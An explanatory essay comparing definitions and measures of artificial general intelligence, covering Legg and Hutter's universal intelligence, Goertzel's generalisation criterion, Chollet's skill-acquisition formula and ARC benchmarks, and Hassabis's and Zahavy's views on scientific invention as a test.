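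The formula has serious drawbacks. No computer can calculate K in general, so Legg and Hutter offer a definition rather than a test, though they suggest that a test could estimate the score by sampling environments. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of language can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor altogether, and without that appeal the choice of weights needs another defence.

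### Why the yardstick is human

Legg and Hutter's sum includes every environment a computer could simulate. People are good at the things they evolved to do, and they have experience of hardly any of these environments. In Digital Disruption, Goertzel says, for example, that he cannot find his way through a 750-dimensional maze or prove a randomly generated theorem 10,000 characters long.

People can also fail in simple environments, because a short program can produce output that looks random. A very short program can generate the digits of the square root of two, so a game of guessing the next digit would carry a fairly heavy weight, but a person who didn't recognise the sequence would do no better than chance.

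The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight and chooses the action with the best expected result. Nobody could build it, because it would have to calculate K, which is uncomputable. Goertzel concludes that people are "nowhere near" the maximum. Legg and Hutter were unsure whether people would even score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for signals from the human senses, and they left the question to experiment.

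Goertzel's mathematics gives a scale of generality but no threshold above which a system counts as general. Requiring complete generality would be useless, since no person or buildable machine could achieve it. Goertzel instead asks for roughly human-level generalisation, because people are the most general thinkers we know. He told Musser that this level is "an arbitrary point". According to Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel would rather not compare machines with people at all, though he accepts that economists and sociologists need to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and denies that people are general thinkers.

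### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, who wrote the 2007 statement with Goertzel, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", in the version that Legg and Hutter quote. The definition doesn't refer to people or to a total score. For Wang, intelligence consists of coping with this sort of shortage, as an emergency doctor does with ten minutes, half the test results and a patient who doesn't match the textbook.

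Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence should not mention limited resources. They argue that doing so is superfluous if every real system has limits anyway, and wrong if somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain.

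The rat is a good reason not to rate an agent as more intelligent because it uses fewer resources, but Wang's definition does not require that. Legg and Hutter's real disagreement with Wang is over Maudlin's enormous table of ready-made replies. They "simply do not care" whether an agent works by looking up answers, as long as it succeeds in enough environments. By Wang's definition, the table would not be intelligent, because it never adapts and would need practically unlimited storage.

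Wang's definition is also less demanding in one respect. He says his own system, NARS, can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. It might do badly at first, or behave quite unlike a person, and still count as intelligent if it adapts within its limits. Wang reports that critics find this vague, and such a system would not satisfy Goertzel's informal definition, which requires it to generalise about as well as people do. Wang also reports that definitions based on problems humans can solve have been criticised as anthropocentric, and he thinks many current arguments about language models stem from these definitions.

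### Reasons for asking for more than breadth

New cases keep arising that nobody has trained for. Goertzel points out that a hundred years ago nobody knew how to do many of the tasks that now appear on the internet, and he expects the internet in fifty years to be just as surprising. Developers can retrain their models on newer text, but only after somebody has done the new thing and written about it. In early 2020 doctors had to treat covid-19 before anyone had experience with it. A system that needed thousands of worked examples would not have been ready for the first wave, whereas doctors reasoned from what they knew about other infections.

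This shows that someone must be able to go beyond their training, but not that every intelligent system must. Most people invented none of the past century's new tasks and learned them from the few who did. Goertzel's comparison is partly between a language model and all of humanity. He says it is not entirely clear how one model would compare with one person on Legg and Hutter's measure, and is confident only that humanity as a whole would score far higher than the models of 2023.

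Research is another reason to care whether a machine can go beyond its training, since a result already in the training text is not a discovery. Goertzel told Digital Disruption that before breakfast that morning he had used AI tools to make about ten programs for testing an algorithm. Each would once have taken him half a day, but the algorithm was his own idea, and he described the tools as "not remotely AGI". This is a good reason to want machines that have ideas, but a weaker reason to include original research in the definition of general intelligence, because most people never do any. Much useful research also applies known methods to new cases, which may not take a system very far beyond its training.

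Another reason to value generality is that it can save the cost of teaching a system each new job. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything", and wanted a system that would acquire new knowledge and skills by itself. Goertzel complains that the usual way of training neural networks adjusts the whole network in one large batch, which is why companies release a series of numbered models instead of one that keeps learning. He favours predictive coding, which could update parts of a network separately, though nobody had made it work at a huge scale when he gave the interview. But the size of the saving depends on the price of training. If teaching System A a new job took an afternoon and cost ten pounds, its owner would have little reason to prefer System B.

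The best reason to define general intelligence this way is that success on familiar tasks is a poor predictor of success on unfamiliar ones. Legg and Hutter observe that Garry Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless. They add that a computer could get a respectable IQ score by using special-purpose tricks for number sequences and verbal analogies, yet be no good at anything else.

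Supporters of the breadth view can accept this as advice to test systems on unfamiliar tasks, and still say that a system is general because it can do many things. The disagreement matters only for a system like A, which has passed every test anyone can think of and has been trained for all of them. Supporters of breadth would say that A is general, while supporters of the generalisation criterion would say that we don't yet know.

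### Two claims about current models

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thought the models were like an extreme version of the first.

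Sutskever's comparison is similar to that of Systems A and B, but he also claimed that the models fall short on unfamiliar work, whereas A's training record doesn't show whether A does. Long practice doesn't by itself make anyone worse at other things, and the first student might have been as talented as the second. Sutskever had spent years building such models, so his judgement deserves some weight, but it was an impression rather than a measurement, and companies have since replaced the models he was describing.

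Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet, or use vast amounts of computing power to answer the simplest query, as the models do. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, but would learn and reason much better.

Bach's standard is much higher than Goertzel's, since no person could meet it either. It also concerns how much a system needs to get started, rather than how far it can go from there. One system might need a million books and then go far beyond them, while another might learn chess from a dozen games and never be able to do anything else. Bach's complaint about computing power is closer to Wang's definition, in which doing well with limited resources is part of being intelligent. People learn to talk from far fewer words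 than a language model reads, but they start with a prior that evolution took a very long time to produce, so comparing the amount of text each has processed is not quite fair.

### How far is a leap?

Goertzel's definition gives no way to measure the size of a leap and sets no minimum size. It therefore doesn't settle whether the hedgerow job is a leap or a short step for a model that has read about hedgerows, carbon and tax credits.

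Goertzel replies that biologists manage well without a crisp definition of life, even when they study viruses, which are a borderline case. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a particular model is AGI, because a disputed model is also a borderline case.

The vagueness would matter less if general systems differed sharply in kind from narrow ones. Goertzel suspects that they do. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building a system with broad scope and strong generalisation is fundamentally different from building a narrower one. If so, there may be a natural gap between the two kinds of system, and the exact position of the line won't matter much. But Goertzel reports that many newer enthusiasts expect steady improvement of existing neural networks to lead to AGI, in which case any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary.

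In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel suggested that a finished human-level AGI might be fairly easy to recognise, for example by whether a robot could graduate from university, and that partial progress might be much harder to measure. The first suggestion has aged badly, because a language model trained on the textbooks, past papers and model answers for most degrees would not need to go nearly as far beyond its training to graduate as any system of 2014 would have.

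Examiners could apply the standard "about as well as people do" by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks with the same instructions and comparing the results. They would still have to decide which people and which tasks to use, and one set of tasks could hardly settle the matter. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. The standard is vague, but Deep Blue clearly fails it wherever anybody draws the line.

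### A system trained on nearly everything

A harder objection to answer is that a system may never need to go beyond its training. If its developers have trained it on nearly everything people do, there may be no unfamiliar jobs left, and it hardly matters whether the system could have done one.

Goertzel answered by replacing "narrow" with "closed-scope". He held that the language models of 2023 were still narrow, but that people failed to notice because the models covered a broader range of tasks than any one person. That range was still closed, limited to what people already knew how to do when developers collected the training text.

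Goertzel is right about the definition, because making a list of skills longer does not give a system the ability to go beyond the list. But the objection still holds in practice. Most jobs change little from year to year, and an employer who wants the payroll done does not need a system that can go beyond its training. A closed-scope system could take over a large part of the economy, and Goertzel himself calls the 95% system potentially very useful. The ability to go beyond training would then matter mainly in research, in emergencies and wherever the work is changing quickly.

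### Goertzel on GPT-6 Astra

TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI* quotes Goertzel calling the model "a remarkable achievement in AI engineering" and unmatched as a technical assistant, while warning people not to mistake better pattern matching for progress towards AGI. He judged the later GPT-6 Astra in much the same way, saying that it was faster than he was but lacked a creative spark, though he told Musser that it helped him get more done.

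The remark about speed is not an objection on either Goertzel's own definition or the breadth view. He has a doctorate in mathematics and designs AI systems for a living, so a machine that could do everything he can do would be well above the human average. His case therefore rests on the missing spark. That is one experienced user's impression, and a model that someone uses mainly to carry out his own ideas has few chances to show ideas of its own.

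Some evidence suggests that Astra can go beyond its training. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, included Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in its review. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out even the aim. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Small puzzle games are only one kind of unfamiliar task, and Astra may still be bad at others. But anyone who says that it cannot go beyond its training now needs to name unfamiliar tasks that ordinary people can do and Astra can't.

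## Chollet's measure: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then at Google, defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills. His measure takes into account how far a system has gone beyond its training and how much training it needed first, neither of which Goertzel's definition gives a way to measure. If two systems end up equally good at an unfamiliar task, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent.

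### Buying skill

Chollet's main argument is that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because its developers can increase that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by adding more and more training data.

To show how data can produce skill, Chollet describes a program that is little more than a table pairing situations in a video game with good moves. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar entry and copies its move. It would play badly with a thousand entries and could play superbly with enough billions of them, but it would handle anything new just as crudely.

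Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this table. OpenAI trained its system Five on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play in the team video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100, whereas a strong human player can usually play well with a new character on the first try. When OpenAI let the public play against Five, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

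Chess skill is a sign of wider intelligence in people, but Deep Blue showed that it is not in machines. Chollet argues that this is because people have to learn the game, whereas Deep Blue's engineers worked out how a computer could play it. He therefore attributes the intelligence to the engineers and considers the finished program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

Testing a system on more tasks does not help measure its intelligence if its developers know all the tasks in advance, because they can program or train it for each one. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when skill is the only goal.

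### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation shows no generalisation, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar kind after seeing many examples. An image classifier does this when it correctly labels a new photograph of a cat.

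Broad generalisation covers a whole area of activity, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. A robot capable of it could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks, across a wide range of fields, that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Chollet's only examples are living things, above all people, who can learn linear algebra with brains that evolved for other purposes. In 2019 he thought even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

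A situation can be new to a system without being new to its developers. Suppose a self-driving car has only driven in California, but its engineers have written rules for driving on snow. If the car copes with its first snowstorm, the engineers' foresight may fully explain its success. Foresight can't explain it if the car also copes with an escaped ostrich, which nobody at the company had considered. Chollet calls the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers "developer-aware generalisation". He thinks tests of intelligence should measure it, whereas ordinary machine-learning tests check only that the cases are new to the system.

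Chollet gives the example of ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that answered geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its author, Evans, had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the program, so the success was mostly his. Developer-aware generalisation is harder to judge for LLMs, because their developers have read hardly any of the training text. A stricter standard would require the situation to be new also to everyone who wrote that text.

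### The formula

Chollet turned his definition into a formula:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Roughly, a system's rating on a task is its skill, multiplied by how much the task demands beyond practice, divided by all the relevant information the system had. The measure averages these ratings over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. P, E and GD are all measured against the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, which the list below calls "the solution".

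- ω (omega) is the value we place on the task, and θ (theta) is the pass mark, the level of skill that counts as having learned it.
- C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice, and p(C) is its probability. Σ means adding up the results for every curriculum that gets the system to the pass mark. A system that gets there only half the time receives roughly half the rating.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has at the start. If the solution is 1,000 bits long, and somebody with access to the untrained system could write it in 400, then P is 0.6.
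- E stands for experience, the new and relevant information that the system receives during practice, as a share of the solution's length. If a slow learner needs the same information again, it counts again. Repeats after the system has learned it do not count.
- GD stands for generalisation difficulty. Take the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice. GD is the share of the solution that somebody would still have to write if they had that program and the untrained system. (Chollet's wording calls this the share "explained" by practice, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, which is what his argument needs.)

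Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for the future takes more than the simplest summary of the past. The result depends on the label chosen for the test point, since the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been "false". But the example does show that the simplest rule that fits past data can discard useful information.

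Suppose two systems learn a new card game, and both reach the pass mark of 80 points. The solution is 1,000 bits long, the value of the task is 1, and each system is certain to pass. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Skill reached | 80 | 80 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Priors plus experience | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
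| **Rating** | **4** | **40** |

System X's designers built in 600 of the 1,000 bits. It had to learn the other 400, and needed to see each one three and a half times on average, for a total of 1,400 bits of experience. Its practice games covered almost everything in the test, so the difficulty was only 0.1. Its rating is 80 × 0.1 ÷ 2, or 4.

System Y started with 200 bits and learned the other 800 the first time it received them. Its practice games were less like the test, and a program that was perfect only at those games would have lacked half of what the test required. Y's rating is 80 × 0.5 ÷ 1, or 40. The two systems would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure Y is ten times as intelligent.

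Built-in knowledge can lower a system's rating in two ways. It increases the priors, and it can reduce the generalisation difficulty, because a system that starts with much of the answer has less to work out.

### Why nobody can calculate the rating

Like K in Legg and Hutter's formula, these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly for real tasks. Finding a program that does a job may be easy, and its length gives an upper limit. To show that it is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those would run for a very long time without producing an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always tell whether a program will eventually finish.

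Chollet therefore wrote of using a "computable approximation". The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which now runs his benchmarks, uses a crude one to check that its puzzles differ enough. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on a set of small video games, the designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

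### ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this kind of intelligence without calculating the formula. It has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the input into the output. The solver then gets a new input and has three attempts to produce the whole output, with the correct size and every cell correct.

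To control for priors, the puzzles require only "core knowledge", the assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. These are that objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by touching; that some things pursue goals; that small numbers can be compared and added; and that shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. The puzzles contain no words, and solvers don't need to know what an arrow means.

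To control for experience, Chollet gave only a few examples of each rule. He also kept 200 puzzles private, so that developers could not solve them in advance and write the answers into a program. People made most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer who figured out how a program generated puzzles could solve everything it produced.

A very small puzzle, based on one of Chollet's, shows what core knowledge contributes:

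- In the first example, the grid is a row of seven cells, with a red square in cell 1 and a blue square in cell 7. In the output, the red square is in cell 6.
- In the second example, the grid is a column of five cells, with red at the top and blue at the bottom. In the output, red is in the fourth cell down.
- In the test, the grid is a row of nine cells, with red in cell 9 and blue in cell 3.

"Move red five cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Put red in the second-to-last cell" fits both, and would put red in cell 8. Most people would answer cell 4, because they see one object moving towards another until they touch. The examples alone do not rule out cell 8, but people reject it because they already think in terms of objects and contact. A machine without that prior would have much less basis for rejecting it.

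Chollet admitted several weaknesses in ARC. He had not measured the generalisation difficulty of any puzzle, or shown that success at ARC predicts success at anything else. Psychologists do not agree on exactly what people know at birth. His evidence that people could solve every puzzle was that at least one of three high-IQ people had solved each one. He also worried that the puzzles overlapped enough to allow shortcuts.

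Developers found ways to improve their ARC scores without making their systems learn more efficiently. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handmade operations, which relied on built-in knowledge. Later developers could use training data instead. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a laboratory can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process until it has millions of puzzles.

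The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anybody intended it. It gave grids of plain numbers to Google's Gemini 3 without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini 3's training included ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams have since passed 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. By Chollet's argument, we would need to know how each team did it before drawing conclusions about intelligence.

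Two small projects relied on very different resources. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch only on ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules using handmade detectors based on core knowledge, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

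Vakde's network had little built-in knowledge and learned from about a thousand puzzles, whereas Case and Danger supplied most of what their program needed. Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together, so neither approach would automatically score higher. Both projects used public puzzles, which the developers could have studied, so neither result is a strict test of developer-aware generalisation.

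### Pretraining and evolution

An LLM has processed an enormous amount of text before it attempts its first ARC puzzle. It is not obvious whether this stage, called pretraining, counts as a prior or as experience. In Chollet's set-up, practice begins when the system starts on the task, so any knowledge it already has is a prior. One could instead start counting before pretraining and treat all the text as experience.

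Whether pretraining counts as a prior or as experience affects the rating, even though the formula adds the two together. A prior counts each piece of relevant information once, while experience counts it every time a slow learner needs it. Suppose pretraining gave a model 600 bits of a 1,000-bit solution, but the model had to meet each bit five times. Pretraining would add 0.6 to the formula's denominator if treated as a prior, but 3 if treated as experience. Treating it as a prior therefore favours models that learn slowly, other things being equal.

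Chollet's practical answer was to compare only systems with similar priors. He wrote that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes "should not be benchmarked" with it. Taken literally, this would exclude every LLM. The best defence of testing them anyway, that extra knowledge is useless for ARC puzzles, is only partly convincing, because ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact, code-like notation of its own while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. It presumably learned to do this from text about programming and mathematics, subjects that many of the people it was compared with would not have studied.

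Chollet argues that the priors people inherit from evolution include little knowledge unique to humans. Natural selection passes on information very slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for many generations. Other primates share most of what we know at birth, so a test can list this knowledge and allow machines to have it too. He does not want to count innate ways of learning against people, because he considers them to be intelligence itself.

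Chollet's formula does not make this exception. A system's starting state includes its learning procedure, so a person's evolved ability to learn could count as a prior and lower their rating, which Chollet is very unlikely to have intended.

He has a better answer if we treat evolution as the developer. People can play the piano and solve problems in linear algebra, though neither existed when the human brain evolved, so they can handle situations that were new to their "developer" as well as to them. Evolution had no information about pianos, whereas an LLM's training text includes piano lessons, sheet music and arguments about fingering. A supporter of LLMs might say that pretraining is a model's evolution, so we should not count it either, but that comparison would work only for tasks that the text doesn't describe.

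### A human-centred scope

Chollet's measure requires someone to choose which tasks are in scope and how much weight to give each. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people, and considers this both necessary and legitimate. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of rating every possible agent on one absolute scale.

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim across a lake and play basketball, which human bodies did not evolve to do, but would not survive on the surface of Venus. We still call that person fit. Human thinking is limited in a similar way. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible computer methods. For Chollet, "general" means general across the tasks that people care about.

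Chollet's measure is close to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", but a system's rating depends on which tasks someone chooses to include in the scope. If a firm limited the scope to payroll tasks, the top-rated system might be useless at everything else. Chollet accepts that the value of a scope is subjective, and says that we can compare two systems only on tasks that both can learn.

### Efficiency or reach

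The formula averages over tasks, so a system gets no credit for the number it can learn. Suppose one system can learn three card games, with a rating of 40 on each. A second system has the same ratings on those games and can also learn contract law, with a rating of 20. If we averaged over everything each could learn, the first would score 40 and the second only 35. Chollet avoids this absurd result by requiring that systems be compared over a shared scope of tasks. Both systems then score 40, but the second gets no credit for being able to learn law.

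An inefficient learner that needed a million attempts to find a cure for a disease would be far more useful than an efficient one that learned card games in an hour. Efficiency still matters, and the best reason is that practice is often scarce, slow or dangerous. Chollet cites research in which 30 million examples were not enough to teach a neural network to drive by imitation. An efficient learner is also more likely to cope with the next unfamiliar task, for which there may be hardly any examples.

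Efficiency matters less where a system can easily practise many times and a computer can check the answers, as in much of programming and mathematics. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that reasoning models can automate work in such fields if they already have enough knowledge of the subject.

How efficient a system is also depends on which resource is measured. The 2019 formula measures information, though Chollet mentioned computing power, time, energy and risk as alternatives. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game but not the computing between them. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used about half as many moves per level as the median person, but a full run cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize estimates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

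### Chollet's view after GPT-6 Astra

In February 2026 Chollet expected AI systems to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", according to a post quoted in intenex's Hacker News discussion. He added that scores would rise quickly if the big laboratories targeted it. His foundation expected that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more moves than people. Astra proved the foundation wrong in September. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and that he now expected AGI sooner.

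Chollet changed his forecast but apparently not his definition of AGI. ARC Prize's report on Astra, which he reviewed before publication, still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition requires breadth as well as efficiency, so a system could learn small games faster than people do and still fall short.

The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was consistent in declining to call Astra AGI. But Astra's result weakens an argument the foundation made in April, that AI models can reason well only in fields they already know a lot about, while people have no such limit. Astra worked out the rules and aims of games it had never seen. The foundation can still reply that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and it is now considering benchmarks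 for open-ended innovation.

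## Scientific invention as the test of general intelligence

Goertzel and Chollet ask whether a system can handle tasks that are unfamiliar to it. The strictest version of the generalisation criterion requires a system to produce a scientific theory or concept that is new to everyone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the best-known supporter of this version.

### Hassabis's test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports him saying that a system that could do this would be AGI. In another version, the training material stops at 1901 and the target is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion.

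The test follows from Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He regards the human brain as the only proof that general intelligence is possible. A brain came up with relativity, so a machine that couldn't do the same would lack an ability that brains have. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

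Hassabis similarly distinguishes playing the board game Go brilliantly from inventing it. His company's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with moves that professionals found startlingly original. AlphaGo had fixed rules and a clear result at the end of every game, but whoever invented Go had neither and had to judge whether a set of rules would be worth playing.

Passing the test would be impressive, but it would not make a system AGI, even by Hassabis's definition. A program that specialised in finding physical theories might discover general relativity but be unable to do everyday tasks such as planning a holiday.

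### Zahavy's argument that language models cannot jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that current language models could not invent general relativity. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from three kinds of inference described by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated them with a bag of beans:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from this bag, so these beans are white.
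- **Induction** finds a rule from many cases. Every handful from this bag has been white, so all the beans in it are probably white.
- **Abduction** guesses at an explanation. There are white beans on the table, next to a bag that holds only white beans, so they probably came from the bag.

Zahavy also counts guessing a new rule as abduction, if the rule would explain something surprising.

He then uses a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A curved line jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. Further lines lead from the axioms to their logical consequences, which scientists can check against experience.

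Zahavy thinks AI is already good at working out the consequences of axioms. He considers it plausible that a language model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could derive general relativity. It might also have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

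The hard part is getting the axioms. Deduction can't supply them because it starts from them. Zahavy argues that induction could not have supplied them either, because there was hardly any evidence against Newton's theory. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that all objects fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory requires. The only known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, since they had found Neptune in 1846 by investigating oddities in Uranus's orbit.

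A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have had almost none to reduce. Looking for the shortest description of the data, which some AI researchers regard as the essence of discovery, would not have helped either. Adding one planet to Newton's theory takes only a few numbers, whereas general relativity replaces the geometry of space and time. Much of the evidence for Einstein's theory, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun, came after he had finished it.

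Einstein's thinking about gravity illustrates the remaining kind of inference, abduction. In 1907 he had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed lift that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Physicists call this the equivalence principle.

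Zahavy argues that Einstein made his discovery by imagining physical sensations, and that language models can't do this because they have only processed words about falling. He suggests giving AI a simulated world in which it can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable. *Einstein World Models* (2026) similarly proposes a language model that can run a simulation while reasoning, much as current models use a search engine.

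### Whether scarce data rules out a language model

Zahavy is right that nobody could have found general relativity by fitting a curve to the measurements of 1911. But his argument about prediction errors applies to a system trained on planetary positions, and a language model is trained on text. The text of 1911 contained an obvious contradiction between special relativity, which implies that no influence can travel faster than light, and Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. Zahavy accepts that a model might notice such a contradiction, but he doubts that it could choose the right new axioms to resolve it.

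He also says that the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because they give too few examples for induction. AI systems now solve most of them, so by his own account machines can already make small leaps. His case therefore depends on the claim that larger leaps need physical experience.

Quantum theory is a difficulty for that claim. In 1900 Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in separate amounts, given by the formula E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. Nothing in bodily experience suggests this, and Planck didn't need to imagine an experience such as falling off a roof to reach it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) uses his case to argue that new axioms become necessary when a theory faces a contradiction too large to patch. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy at high frequencies, and no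 small correction could fix that. The paper's account doesn't quite fit the history, because Planck was mainly trying to derive a formula he already knew matched the measurements.

Zahavy limits his argument to the physical sciences, so the mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 don't refute it.

Zahavy's argument also does not match Hassabis's test. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper, so a system trained on everything up to 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy considers the great leap. It would still have to take the large step of working out that gravity is a curvature of space and time. The 1901 version avoids this problem because Einstein had not yet published anything on relativity.

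### Deutsch on explanations

Zahavy's argument depends on the data having been scarce. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the amount of data makes no difference. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that nobody derives a theory from observations. People guess at explanations and criticise them, and observations only help to eliminate the bad guesses.

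In a 2012 essay on artificial intelligence, Deutsch recalled that for most of his life every calendar he saw gave a year beginning with 19. He was not surprised when years started beginning with 20, because he knew how calendars work. Simply extrapolating from the calendars he had seen would have predicted another 19.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A different goddess with a different grievance would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is hard to change without making it fail, and it also implies that Australia has summer in December.

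Deutsch thinks a mind is general if it can create explanations, and that every person's mind can do this. His standard is therefore less exclusive than Hassabis's. He also thinks nobody will be able to program this ability until philosophers understand it better. That claim is harder to accept, because evolution produced creative people without anyone understanding creativity, and training might produce a creative machine in the same way.

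Learning to predict text also doesn't limit a model to simple extrapolation. A model trained on text from before 2000 would correctly predict that 2000 would follow 1999, because many people had written about the coming millennium. Deutsch could reply that the model had borrowed the explanation from those people. To answer him, we would need a model trained only on text written before anyone had thought of the explanation.

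### GPT-1900

A vintage language model is one trained only on text from before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called GPT-1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory and relativity. It has about 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hla trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900, then on more physics texts and example conversations.

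The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model card for one version, describes giving the model observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain and asking it to reason about why. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Faint violet light can do this even when bright red light can't, which makes little sense if light is simply a wave. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by proposing that light carries its energy in separate packets.

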